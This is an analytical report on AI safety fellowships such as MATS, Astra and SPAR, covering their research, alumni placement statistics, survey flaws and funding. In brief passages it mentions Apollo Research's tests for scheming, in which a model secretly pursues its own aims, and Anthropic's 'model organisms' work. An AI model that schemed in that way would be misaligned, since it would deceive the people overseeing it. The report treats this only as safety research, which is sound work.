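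In late 2022, Lee Sharkey, who mentored in several early cohorts, and two colleagues at Conjecture proposed using a sparse autoencoder to find these directions. They tested it mainly on artificial data, where they knew the correct directions. Hoagy Cunningham and three others then worked with Sharkey to apply it to small language models.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input through a wide middle layer, most of which must stay inactive. For a list of neuron activations *x*, it computes

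*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and *M* and *b* are learned. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises large or numerous entries in *c*, and α sets the balance between them. Since the network has to rebuild each input from a few active entries, each entry tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

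To check this, the researchers had a language model describe what activated each entry, and then predict from the description alone when the entry would be active. The predictions were more accurate than those for features found by standard methods such as principal component analysis. Anthropic published a more detailed study using the same technique a few weeks later, so the field would soon have had the method without MATS, and the paper may have mattered most as research training for the people who wrote it.

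Some fellows extend work their mentors have published. Alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo had released models of how fast AI might advance. Two fellows, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, joined them to build a successor, the AI Futures Model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) say it still needs "much intuition and guesswork".

### Publications

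In January 2026 MATS counted more than 160 papers by its fellows, with 7,800 citations and an h-index of 40, meaning that 40 of the papers had at least 40 citations each. By August, when it had 631 alumni, MATS counted more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. Citations more than doubled while the number of papers grew by about a third, possibly because citations of older papers rose quickly or because MATS changed how it counts.

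Recent fellows have had less time to publish. In the 2025 alumni survey, 56 of 73 respondents from the summer 2023 to winter 2024–25 cohorts had published something since MATS, compared with 12 of 33 from summer 2025.

Before its general support, Open Philanthropy awarded $20.0 million, or about $125,000 for each of the 160 papers. The true cost per paper was probably higher, because other donors contributed and some papers may have come from the summer 2025 cohort, which these awards did not cover. But the money was not only for papers. MATS expects more benefit from fellows' later careers than from their research in the programme, and some mentors encourage fellows to change direction often, even if they finish less.

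## Where alumni work afterwards

MATS cites its alumni's jobs as the main evidence of its success. In late 2025, Kidd told potential donors that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 worked on AI safety and 10 per cent had founded AI safety organisations or teams.

MATS has repeated both percentages in slightly different words. In its call for summer 2026, it applied them to all alumni and referred to start-ups instead of organisations or teams. In its call for autumn 2026, it again limited them to people who finished before 2025, but wrote that 10 per cent had co-founded start-ups that were still active. An alumnus who set up a safety team inside an existing company would count as a founder in Kidd's version but probably not in the later ones. The 10 per cent stayed the same while the definition narrowed, so it can only be a rough figure.

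None of these statements includes a headcount, but other figures allow an estimate. The first four cohorts had about 157 alumni, and the winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows. Adding the summer 2024 cohort brings the total before 2025 to a little under 300. On that basis, about 230 alumni were working on AI safety and nearly 30 had founded something.

MATS probably got the 80 per cent figure by looking up where its alumni work. In 2024, a reader asked how many fellows had gone on to work at AI companies. MATS replied that its survey data were incomplete and that it was researching where each alumnus worked, which was usually public. If the 80 per cent comes from that search, it may cover nearly everyone and would be less affected by people not replying. But MATS would then have had to decide who works on safety, often from little more than a job title.

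### What counts as working on AI safety

In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS cohorts (46 per cent) answered the programme's first alumni survey. Of these, 49 per cent described their work as "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29 per cent as independent alignment research. MATS added these together and reported that 78 per cent were working on alignment, a broad category that can include internships and independent research.

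More than a third of that 78 per cent were therefore independent researchers, who may live on short grants or savings. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to go back to. For a funder that wants more people working on the problem, an independent researcher who does good work is a success. The 49 per cent is more relevant to someone deciding whether to leave a job for the fellowship, though it includes internships.

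The answers about job applications also suggest that fewer alumni had found permanent posts. Since MATS, 54 per cent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64 per cent of those who gave details had accepted an offer. At most about 25 of the 72 respondents had found a job this way, and 39 per cent wanted job recommendations from MATS. Some respondents had finished less than a year earlier, and the field has grown since, so the share with jobs is probably higher now.

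Some alumni described work that is hard to classify. One was a first-year graduate student at Oxford continuing research begun at MATS. Another was doing a project at AI Safety Camp, which is itself a training programme. A third was a postdoc researching other subjects and thinking about alignment in their spare time. MATS did not publish which category each of them chose. Kidd was one of about five fellows in the Stanford trial, so the category could also include the people who run MATS.

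### The 2025 survey

MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 survey but analysed only the 106 from people whose latest cohort was summer 2023 or later, because it had application data for those cohorts. The table below combines each cohort with its extension.

| Latest cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab | Funding received since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, summer 2023 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
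| 5.0, winter 2023–24 | 10 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 6.0, summer 2024 | 23 | 100% | 78% | 65% |
| 7.0, winter 2024–25 | 30 | 93% | 73% | 30% |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | 33 | 97% | 94% | 21% |
| **All** | **106** | **95%** | **81%** | **46%** |

MATS wrote beside its original table that between 50 and "80%+" of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety nonprofit or company, but the table has no figure below 83 per cent. The table can't be right about frontier labs, although MATS's tables are more reliable than its commentary elsewhere in the analysis. If 95 per cent of respondents worked at safety organisations and 81 per cent at frontier labs, at least 81 of the 106 people would have to be in both groups. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension as working at a frontier lab, although the extension had begun less than a month before the quarter ended.

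The most likely explanation is a mistake in classifying the answers. The column for safety organisations uses the same question about employers, so the mistake may have affected it too. The 50 to 80 per cent in the commentary may come from a separate count by type of employer, which would leave out people in universities and government. That range is closer to the earlier survey and to Kidd's 80 per cent, but MATS doesn't explain how it calculated the range.

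The funding column is more plausible. Of the 43 respondents whose latest cohort was summer 2024 or earlier, 33 had received funding since MATS, compared with 16 of the 63 from later cohorts. Recent alumni have had less time to apply for grants, and MATS now pays for extensions that fellows once had to fund themselves. MATS also counted blank answers as "no".

MATS's commentary also conflicts with its table on benefits. MATS wrote that professional connections and a stronger CV dominated the list and that fewer people named skills, but skills came first in the table. The commentary makes more sense if connections, a stronger CV and a mentor's reference count as one group, with 75 mentions against 32 for skills. But respondents could apparently name several benefits, so those 75 mentions may come from far fewer people.

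How to interpret MATS's placement figures depends partly on whether alumni benefited more from the skills they learned or from a reference or a line on their CV. Skills make alumni better at the work. A reference or CV line mainly helps an employer choose between candidates, so when there are more good candidates than jobs, part of one candidate's gain comes at another's expense.

### Alumni who did not reply

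Alumni who have gone back to ordinary software work have less reason to answer such a survey than those with good jobs at safety organisations. One respondent in 2024 did write that MATS had been slightly negative overall, had left them feeling out of place among AI safety researchers, and had slowed their involvement. Others who felt the same way were probably less likely to reply.

The response rate shows how much this could matter. If *r* is the share of alumni who replied, *a* the share of them who work on AI safety, and *b* the unknown share among everyone else, then the share of all alumni who work on AI safety is

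*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

In the 2024 survey *r* was 0.46 and *a* was 0.78, so the true figure was 0.36 + 0.54*b*, which is between 36 and 90 per cent. MATS does not give a response rate for the 2025 survey, but its 123 replies would be 28 per cent of the 446 alumni MATS counted a few months later. The table below uses 28 per cent as the response rate, along with the doubtful 95 per cent from the 2025 survey.

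| Share of non-respondents working on AI safety | All alumni, 2024 survey | All alumni, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 26% |
| Half | 63% | 62% |
| 80% | 79% | 84% |
| Everyone | 90% | 99% |

The highest and lowest figures are unrealistic, since some non-respondents certainly work on safety and some certainly don't. If half of them do, both surveys imply a figure a little over 60 per cent. For the 2024 survey to match Kidd's 80 per cent, non-respondents would have had to be slightly more likely than respondents to work on safety. That seems unlikely, unless many alumni found such work after the survey.

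MATS can at least be checked in this way because it published its response rate. It was among the most transparent programmes covered by *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of the field's training programmes.

### Public profiles and repeat fellowships

For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay counted alumni using LinkedIn profiles instead of relying on the programmes or their surveys. He found 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. The other eight fellowships cover fields ranging from AI governance to journalism. His data include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he guesses that they make up a third to a half of all participants. The 218 from MATS are 49 per cent of its 446 participants.

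Clay's preliminary result was that around 80 per cent of alumni across the nine fellowships still worked on AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He warned that he had produced this figure very quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide which jobs counted. He later said that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

The match with MATS's own figure is therefore weaker support than it looks. Both counts depend on someone's judgement of which jobs qualify, and MATS's count probably also relied on public profiles. One reader suggested that many of the missing MATS alumni had left the field and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing. They said some senior people might instead have removed it to avoid unwanted messages, but thought this less likely. If many of the missing alumni did leave the field, Clay's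 sample omits many of the people who would lower the percentage.

Clay's figures on repeat fellowships need less judgement.

| | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|
| MATS (218 people) | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| All nine fellowships (647 people) | 12.4% | 11.1% |

People who do several of these programmes tend to do MATS late. The programmes they most often did directly before or after it were SPAR, which runs part-time research projects (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA, a technical bootcamp (7). Clay thinks people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn, so the true numbers are probably higher.

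He found it inefficient that more than a tenth of participants went on to another fellowship. Other readers were less worried. One compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate, and said that about 10 per cent of each MATS cohort had already done MATS once. Another argued that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. A further suggestion was that some people return mainly for the stipend, in which case an ordinary grant would serve them as well without using a mentor's time.

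Repeat fellowships also slightly inflate placement figures, because someone on a second fellowship counts as working on AI safety without having found a job. The effect is small for MATS, because only 15 of the 218 people went on to another fellowship, and some of them will have finished it and found work.

### Alumni at frontier labs

MATS's figures for AI safety work include alumni at the companies that build the most capable models. In the 2024 survey, people on safety teams at these companies generally chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control". Readers who think that joining such a company does harm, whatever the team, would want a separate count, but MATS did not have one at the time.

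MATS also asked alumni in the survey about work on AI capabilities, meaning work to make models more powerful. It first reported that 7 per cent, or five people, did such work, then corrected this to 1.4 per cent, or one person. Two of the five had not finished the programme before winter 2023–24, and so fell outside the survey. Two others replied only in September 2024, after MATS had prepared its statistics. Counting those two would give 4.1 per cent, though MATS thought this misleading because it had left out other late replies. The numbers are small, so the survey shows only that few respondents said they worked on capabilities. Alumni who had moved to such work may also have been less willing to tell a safety programme about it.

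Clay roughly estimated that 4.5 per cent of the people in his data, or around 30, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The estimate covers all nine fellowships, and he did not break it down by company or role. Even if all 30 had come from MATS, they would make up only 14 per cent of its 218 people. The estimate may include people in security or policy, whose work does not necessarily make models more powerful. It excludes anyone who does capabilities work at a smaller company.

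Kidd doubts that safety work can be separated from capabilities work. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, which MATS has sponsored, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers developed it partly as a safety technique, and it helped turn language models into useful products, which drew more money into building them. On this view, an alumnus's team is a poor guide to the effect of their work, although it still shows what their employer pays them to do.

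The labs' safety teams are also among the employers that can hire the most alumni. Kidd said in the same interview that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, while FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, was doubling. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD to join the Anthropic team led by Hubinger, MATS's first mentor. The team was working on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait in order to study it.

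These jobs are hard to get despite fast growth. According to Kidd, hiring managers have money and vacancies but struggle to find people who meet their standard. Growing teams look for people who can soon supervise others, and a fellowship alone may not be enough. Kidd said fellows who leave without a good paper or other piece of work will often struggle because competition is so strong.

### Organisations that alumni founded

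Founders matter to MATS's case out of proportion to their number, because each can create jobs for other researchers. Kidd divides safety researchers into three types. "Iterators" develop existing lines of research through experiments, "amplifiers" manage other researchers, and "connectors" turn theoretical arguments into new lines of research. He says organisations rarely hire connectors, because the good ones are already well known and often lead organisations of their own. Founding an organisation may therefore be the normal career for connectors.

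MATS names Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs among the companies and nonprofits that alumni co-founded. Some alumni may have founded an organisation together, so a count of nearly 30 founders could mean a smaller number of organisations.

Apollo, which Hobbhahn founded after his fellowship, launched in May 2023 with eight people and has grown to around forty, according to Manifund. It built early tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it about $2 million before Manifund's grantmakers added $335,000 in late 2023. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026 as a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit.

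Timaeus, led by the MATS alumnus Jesse Hoogland, studies how neural networks develop as they learn. It received its initial funding of $143,000 in August 2023 from four Manifund grantmakers, including Hubinger and Kidd. Open Philanthropy also gave Timaeus $1,557,000 for operating expenses, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

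In September 2026, Coefficient Giving confirmed that it had approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant so far and almost four times the $43.6 million in published awards for MATS. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and it made the decision within six weeks of their first conversation.

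It is hard to say how much of this grant to credit to Timaeus, and therefore to MATS. Coefficient Giving's announcement mentions Irving but not Timaeus. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20 per cent, or $32 million, because much of the credit may belong to Irving. Treating early donations as shares, Manifund calculated a 53-fold return on the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023. Manifund's own $143,000 would then be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that its regranting programme had cost to date.

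The result depends heavily on the 20 per cent, which is a guess. If Timaeus deserved 5 per cent of the credit, Manifund's stake would be worth $1.9 million. With the 20 per cent kept but the conditional $52 million left out, the stake would be worth just under $5.2 million. Manifund was raising money for its next round of grants when it advertised this return.

A more basic problem is that the calculation measures success by the size of a later grant. Coefficient Giving was already the main funder of MATS and had supported Timaeus before it paid for Resolution. Its $160 million shows that it thinks highly of the new organisation, but it is not yet clear from the research whether that judgement was right. Apollo's record is better evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic have used its tests and don't depend on Coefficient Giving's money.

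Some founders also help MATS directly. Hobbhahn, Hoogland and researchers from Simplex have all returned as mentors, the people Kidd finds hardest to recruit.

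## Other mentored fellowships and who pays for them

Open Philanthropy has also funded at least seven other organisations that run mentored fellowships. Most of their programmes are shorter or cheaper than MATS. The main exception is the Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation. It pays a larger stipend than MATS's main programme and lasts about twice as long.

### Astra's first cohort

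Constellation opened applications for Astra's first cohort, planned for winter 2023–24, and offered fellows housing, travel and a stipend. It had already helped to run a machine-learning bootcamp and a month-long research programme with Redwood, and said that over 15 people from those programmes were working on AI safety.

Astra and MATS ran at about the same time, and four researchers, including Hubinger and Shlegeris, mentored in both. When a reader asked how applicants should choose between them, the reply was that the main differences were the advisers and the location, since Astra fellows would work in Constellation's office and could talk to the researchers who regularly used it.

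The cohort's best-known result is the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Romeo Dean began it during the fellowship, working with Kokotajlo, and the three later founded the AI Futures Project, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Aryan Bhatt worked with Shlegeris, then joined Redwood and now runs a team there. Lifland, Dean and Bhatt have all returned to Astra as mentors.

### The relaunch and the five-month format

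Constellation opened applications for a second round on 28 August 2025, nearly two years after the first. Constellation (2025) advertised a programme of three to six months, which in practice meant three months from 5 January 2026 and an extension to the end of June. The third cohort began in September 2026 and runs until February 2027 as a single five-month term.

With a longer first term, fellows don't have to earn an extension within their first few weeks, as they must at MATS. But Constellation commits to each fellow for five months before anyone has seen how the person works with the mentor, whereas a bad match at MATS would last only 10 to 12 weeks.

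Fellows receive $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months. Those doing empirical research can also spend up to $15,000 a month on computing, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, so one fellow could cost $117,000 over the five months, excluding staff and office space. Both amounts are well above MATS's for autumn 2026, but MATS also covers housing and meals. Constellation provides shared meals but no longer lists housing among the benefits, so much of the larger stipend will go to rent. The gap in computing budgets will close in winter 2027, when MATS raises its budget for technical fellows.

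Much as at MATS, each fellow meets a mentor and a research manager every week. Constellation also has a team that helps fellows find jobs afterwards, and it offers those who want to start an organisation help with operations, hiring and fundraising. Many MATS fellows have needed such help, so paying for it is sensible.

Most fellows work in Berkeley. Those based in Britain can use the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research centre, and Constellation considers remote work in rare cases.

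### Empirical research and strategy

The empirical stream covers alignment, control, model testing and supervision of systems that people cannot easily check. At the start, host organisations pitch projects, and each fellow settles on one with a mentor. Fellows have published an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a language model from China, and work on bringing out a model's full abilities in tests.

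Applicants to this stream go through an initial screen, a coding test, reference checks, work tests and an interview. They need at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include one from its own network. MATS's experience with such references suggests that this preference mainly helps people who already have contacts in the field.

The strategy and governance stream is for people who already know the subject well. Organisations that work at Constellation had complained that even candidates from established AI safety programmes often lacked strategic judgement and initiative, according to Constellation. The stream is meant to develop both. It seeks three kinds of applicant:

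- people with several years in AI safety, who may work on a neglected problem without a mentor;
- junior people who have already shown good strategic thinking, such as MATS alumni;
- mid-career people from fields such as law, policy or national security who know something about AI safety.

Only a few fellows will take the independent route. The others work with a mentor, and all fellows in the stream get $2,000 for workshops and conferences instead of the computing budget, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. A strategy fellow therefore costs much less, about $44,000 in stipend and travel.

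### Mentors from the funder

Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors Constellation lists, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, including Bergal, Mendel and Nadeau. Mendel and Nadeau also mentor at MATS. Coefficient Giving says it is short of grantmakers, and five months of supervised work gives it a long time to assess anyone it might hire.

The conflict of interest is more direct at Astra than at MATS. The funder's staff who mentor at MATS are not on the team that gave MATS its general support. Bergal, who mentors at Astra, is on the capacity-building team, and Astra's host, Constellation, is one of that team's largest grantees. The funder's disclosure rule would cover Bergal's relationship with a fellow who later applied for a grant, but it is less clear how the rule would treat her team's working relationship with Constellation.

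The empirical stream depends less on the funder's staff. Five of its 11 listed mentors are from Redwood. Three others, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, take part through their own companies' safety fellowships, which Constellation helps to run.

### The 80 per cent placement claim

Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at employers including Redwood, METR (which tests what AI models can do), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In a forum post announcing the 2026 round, bruce wrote that 80 per cent had "landed full-time AIS roles after Astra", which would include anyone who has since left such a role.

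Neither version gives the size of the cohort, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the percentage describes. If the cohort was small, one or two people changing jobs would change the percentage noticeably. The claim is stricter than MATS's in specifying full-time roles. However, the first cohort finished in 2024, and its members have had more than two years to find work in a field that was hiring quickly. The cohort that finished in June 2026 will be a better test of the relaunched programme.

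Some of these jobs came directly from the fellowship. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Constellation expects many fellows to join participating organisations, so a placement often means that a mentor's employer has hired someone it had already watched for months. Such hires are useful to the employer and are also the easiest placements to achieve.

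### What the grants to Constellation paid for

Open Philanthropy has made at least three awards to Constellation. The first, $3 million in June 2023, paid for a Berkeley office used by people from about 20 organisations, including some Open Philanthropy staff, according to the funder's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. Constellation was then a project of Redwood.

The largest award was a pair of grants in June 2024 totalling $16.75 million, according to Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*. It covered research, work to speed up research, alignment workshops, residencies and fellowships, and the operating costs of all these. Open Philanthropy published no breakdown, so the award is a poor guide to Astra's costs. Its timing also makes it a poor guide, because the first cohort had probably finished by then and Constellation did not open applications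 for the second for another 14 months.

The third award was $3.2 million in general support, which Open Philanthropy categorised under risks from advanced AI. Constellation could spend it on rent, salaries or anything else within its mission. Part of each award may have gone to Astra, but neither amount represents Astra's budget, because the awards also supported a research centre that serves many organisations.

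Open Philanthropy's award most closely tied to the Astra fellowship is the $617,000 it gave AI Safety Support for Astra participants. Because the money went to participants, it probably excluded most staff and office costs. The full cost per fellow is therefore unknown, even though Open Philanthropy has published more than $22 million in awards to Astra's host.

### Seven other fellowships

The table compares seven more programmes. Clay roughly estimates that 80 per cent of alumni across nine fellowships, including five of these, still work on AI safety, but he does not give a rate for each fellowship. Where a cohort size is not available, the table uses his counts of LinkedIn profiles, which span several years.

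| Fellowship | Terms and selection | Size | Reported placements | Awards from the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Research on AI governance | 118 profiles | Part of Clay's 80% | $600,000 over three years, November 2024, for the whole institute |
| ERA | In Cambridge; originally eight paid weeks in summer | 84 profiles | Part of Clay's 80% | $509,543, March 2022; $822,620, January 2023; $2,344,072 for 2025 |
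| Pivotal | Nine weeks in London; £6,000–8,000, plus £2,000 for housing; interview and work for a specific mentor | About 25 a round | Part of Clay's 80% | $395,608, March 2024; $836,507, November 2024 |
| IAPS | Research at an AI policy think tank | 12 profiles | Part of Clay's 80% | No separate figure |
| PIBBSS | Summer programme for academics | 31 profiles | Part of Clay's 80% | $1,686,290, May 2025 |
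| LASR Labs | In London, for people moving into AI safety | 12–16 a round | 90%, by its own count | $288,732 |
| SPAR | Three months, part-time and remote; mentors review applications | Over 500 expected in the latest round | About 80 people, counted with Kairos's other programmes | $189,350; later awards to Kairos |

The listed amounts and a $195,000 award to Kairos in 2025 add up to $7.9 million, equal to a third of MATS's general support. This total excludes some awards, such as one to ERA in April 2024, and the $50 million that Kairos raised in 2026.

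**GovAI**, the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies how institutions might control AI and helps train people for that work. The $600,000 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*, an entry that failed the site's own source check. Open Philanthropy's support was larger than this, because it made a second grant to GovAI in the same month and another in October. As with Constellation, general support for an institute can't be counted as a fellowship budget. Clay found more alumni from GovAI than from any other programme except MATS.

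**ERA** grew out of a student initiative in Cambridge. Open Philanthropy gave that initiative $509,543 for a summer research programme in 2022 (Longterm Wiki, *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program*) and $822,620 for the next one (Good Ventures, *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)*). Its total support had reached about $1.75 million by December 2023 (EA Forum, *Existential Risk Alliance*), roughly $420,000 more than those two awards combined. The latest award (Open Philanthropy, *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*) is more than four times as large as the first, but it pays for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance.

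ERA's subject has also changed. Its first students researched threats to humanity's survival in general, while the 2025 award is only for risks from advanced AI. The funder shifted its focus towards AI over the same years. ERA may have changed its subject to suit the funder, or both may have responded to the same progress in AI.

**Pivotal** made the same change. Open Philanthropy supported its 2024 summer fellowship for research on global catastrophic risks, according to Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)*, and Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* describes the November 2024 award in similar terms. By 2026, Pivotal was recruiting for AI safety. Fellows meet weekly with an outside mentor and one of Pivotal's research managers, according to its call for applications.

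Based on the stipend reported by Granted AI, Pivotal pays fellows roughly £2,900 to £3,900 a month. Strong projects can continue for up to six months. According to a Harvard FAS careers listing, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, 70 per cent of the fellows who applied for an extension in one recent cohort got funding, close to the rates at MATS. The listing names GovAI, IAPS, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among alumni's employers but gives no placement rate.

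Pivotal benefits from more of the funder's money than its direct grants. Its fellows work at LISA, which received $1,647,005 in general support in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. That is about twice Pivotal's own November 2024 award. Constellation's British fellows use the same building, so the grant supports several programmes.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank. Any Open Philanthropy support for its fellowship may be part of broader grants to the institute. Three IAPS staff members mentor at Astra. Clay found twelve profiles, too few to compare the fellowship's results with those of a larger programme.

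The fellows at **PIBBSS** (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) are academics who look for parallels between natural and machine intelligence that might help with AI safety. Open Philanthropy made three grants for its 2025 summer fellowship in the same month as MATS's general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. Job placements at safety organisations are a poor measure of such a programme, because a biologist who returned to a university post and supervised students on AI safety questions could also be a success.

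**LASR Labs** (London AI Safety Research) aims to help people move into AI safety full-time. If the grant in Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* paid for one round of 12 to 16 fellows, it came to between $18,000 and $24,000 each, about the same as or less than the $24,400 MATS quoted for an additional fellow in summer 2024. The grant may have been only part of the budget or covered more than one round. LASR reports, including in recruitment posts, that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. In a cohort of 12 to 16, each person accounts for 6 to 8 percentage points.

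**SPAR**, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is the largest of the seven. According to SPAR, its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, covering governance, security and biosecurity as well as alignment. Mentors review applications for their own projects. According to Kairos, they have included employees of Google DeepMind, METR and Open Philanthropy. The programme is part-time and remote, so it doesn't need housing or offices, and students and people with jobs can take part.

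SPAR had its own small grant of $189,350, according to Open Philanthropy's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research — Research Mentorship Program*. It then moved to Kairos, a new organisation that described itself as a permanent home for SPAR and for a programme supporting people who build up the field. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months during 2026. If SPAR takes 500 people, it will accept about 8 per cent of applicants. By comparison, 5 per cent of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort accepted places.

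### Who paid Kairos's $50 million

Coefficient Giving funded all of it through a two-year commitment, according to Kairos (2026). The funder had given Kairos $195,000 in general support in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos — General Support*. The new commitment is $25 million a year, more than double the $11.8 million a year that MATS gets in general support. Kairos had three staff in January 2026.

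SPAR will receive only part of this funding. Kairos also supports university AI safety groups, runs short workshops and, with Constellation, offers a residency for people who organise projects rather than do research. It plans to add an incubator for new organisations and a team for urgent one-off projects. For SPAR, it wants to hire research managers and stop minimising computing costs. Research managers and computing are two of the main expenses at MATS, so SPAR is likely to move closer to the MATS model.

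Kairos gave two reasons for growing so fast. It now estimates that the most promising people in its programmes start doing useful work within five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. It also believes that the field has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. The new estimate is relevant to the worry that there may be too little time for training to be useful, but it is based on Kairos's observation of a top group it selected itself, perhaps the best tenth of SPAR's participants.

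Kairos's placement figure is lower than those of MATS and Astra. Kairos used an AI agent to search for former participants in all its programmes who now work full-time in AI safety, then checked each one by hand. It found about 80, which it calls a conservative count. Kairos had trained over 600 people by late 2025, so the count represents at most about 13 per cent of them. This is not evidence that SPAR does worse than MATS, because many SPAR participants are still students, and a part-time project is often their first.

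The commitment also gave the funder some influence over what Kairos does. Kairos thanked Bergal and the capacity-building team for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". A young organisation would find it hard to refuse advice that comes with $50 million, though Kairos may have agreed with the advice or asked for it.

Readers of the announcement raised other concerns. One warned that if Kairos grew too quickly, its leaders might be unable to steer it. Another thought it was pursuing too many new directions at once and overestimating how easily it could tell whether each was working. A third asked how it would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster, and suggested a programme that encourages people to leave if they conclude they are making matters worse.

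### What changes when a company pays

Anthropic pays for the Anthropic Fellows Program itself, so it can decide the programme's size, subjects and terms without asking a philanthropic funder. It can also hire the best fellows. Because Anthropic needs safety researchers, the programme is partly a recruitment cost, and the company does not have to justify it as a charitable investment.

The two kinds of funding overlap. An Anthropic researcher may mentor through the company's own fellowship or through MATS, which is running an Anthropic stream in autumn 2026. Anthropic pays for fellows in its own program, while philanthropic money pays most of the cost of a MATS fellow, who may be doing much the same work for the same mentor. Anthropic contributes its researchers' time in both cases, and mentors at MATS have no other costs.

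Donors could let Anthropic, a wealthy company, pay for the fellows it is willing to fund, and spend their own money on work it has little reason to support, such as research on regulating AI companies. But a MATS fellow meets researchers from many organisations and has less reason to take a job with the mentor's employer. Donors who want independent critics of the labs may think that worth paying for, although the foundation behind most of this money also holds shares in Anthropic.

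The companies' programmes also use Constellation, which helps to run the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships and whose office, programmes and general running Open Philanthropy has paid for. The companies may pay Constellation for its services, in which case the grants do not subsidise the companies. Either way, a programme in which a company pays the fellows and a charity hosts them would be harder to build without the earlier grants to the charity.

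Other sources of money are growing too. Coefficient Giving gave about 70 per cent of the 2025 total across the funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and expects to give about 56 per cent of the 2026 total. Its share is falling mainly because Longview Philanthropy expects to increase its giving from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, expects to give $250 million. The 2026 figures are forecasts for AI safety as a whole, and fellowships may get little of the new money. But a programme whose main donor withdrew would have more funders to approach than it had a year ago.

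### What changes without a major donor

According to the audit of the field's training programmes, AI Safety Camp has run since 2018, longer than MATS, on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. Even $300,000 would cover only two or three empirical fellows at Astra, counting just their stipends and maximum computing budgets. At MATS, it would pay for about seven more fellows in a cohort whose staff and offices are already funded.

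The camp's survival is evidence that newcomers can start research projects without the funder's money. Large grants mainly buy time and resources. MATS can pay people to leave their jobs for months, give them a desk near other researchers, and let them train models that would cost thousands of dollars a month to run. Someone with savings or a flexible university course may need none of this to begin, but someone who has rent to pay and a project that needs a lot of computing probably does.

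AI Safety Camp also commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including an unflattering estimate. Someone replying on MATS's behalf suggested that the camp did so because its fundraising was largely unsuccessful, while programmes with secure funding had less reason to pay for such a study. That is plausible, because a large donor can ask for private information and judge for itself, whereas a programme that depends on many smaller donors has to persuade them in public.

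Cheap programmes can also prepare people for expensive ones. Clay found nine people who had moved directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS, in either direction, though the camp was not among the nine fellowships he set out to study. The funder may therefore benefit from camp work it did not pay for.

### How fellows move between programmes

Technical and governance fellowships have separate networks, one around MATS and one around GovAI. Clay counted 13 direct links between GovAI and ERA, as many as between MATS and SPAR. GovAI has little more than half as many profiles as MATS, so its link with ERA is nearly twice as strong, relative to its size, as MATS's link with SPAR. GovAI and IAPS have the next most links on the governance side, with nine. Six people connect the two networks because they did both MATS and ERA, and four did both GovAI and Pivotal.

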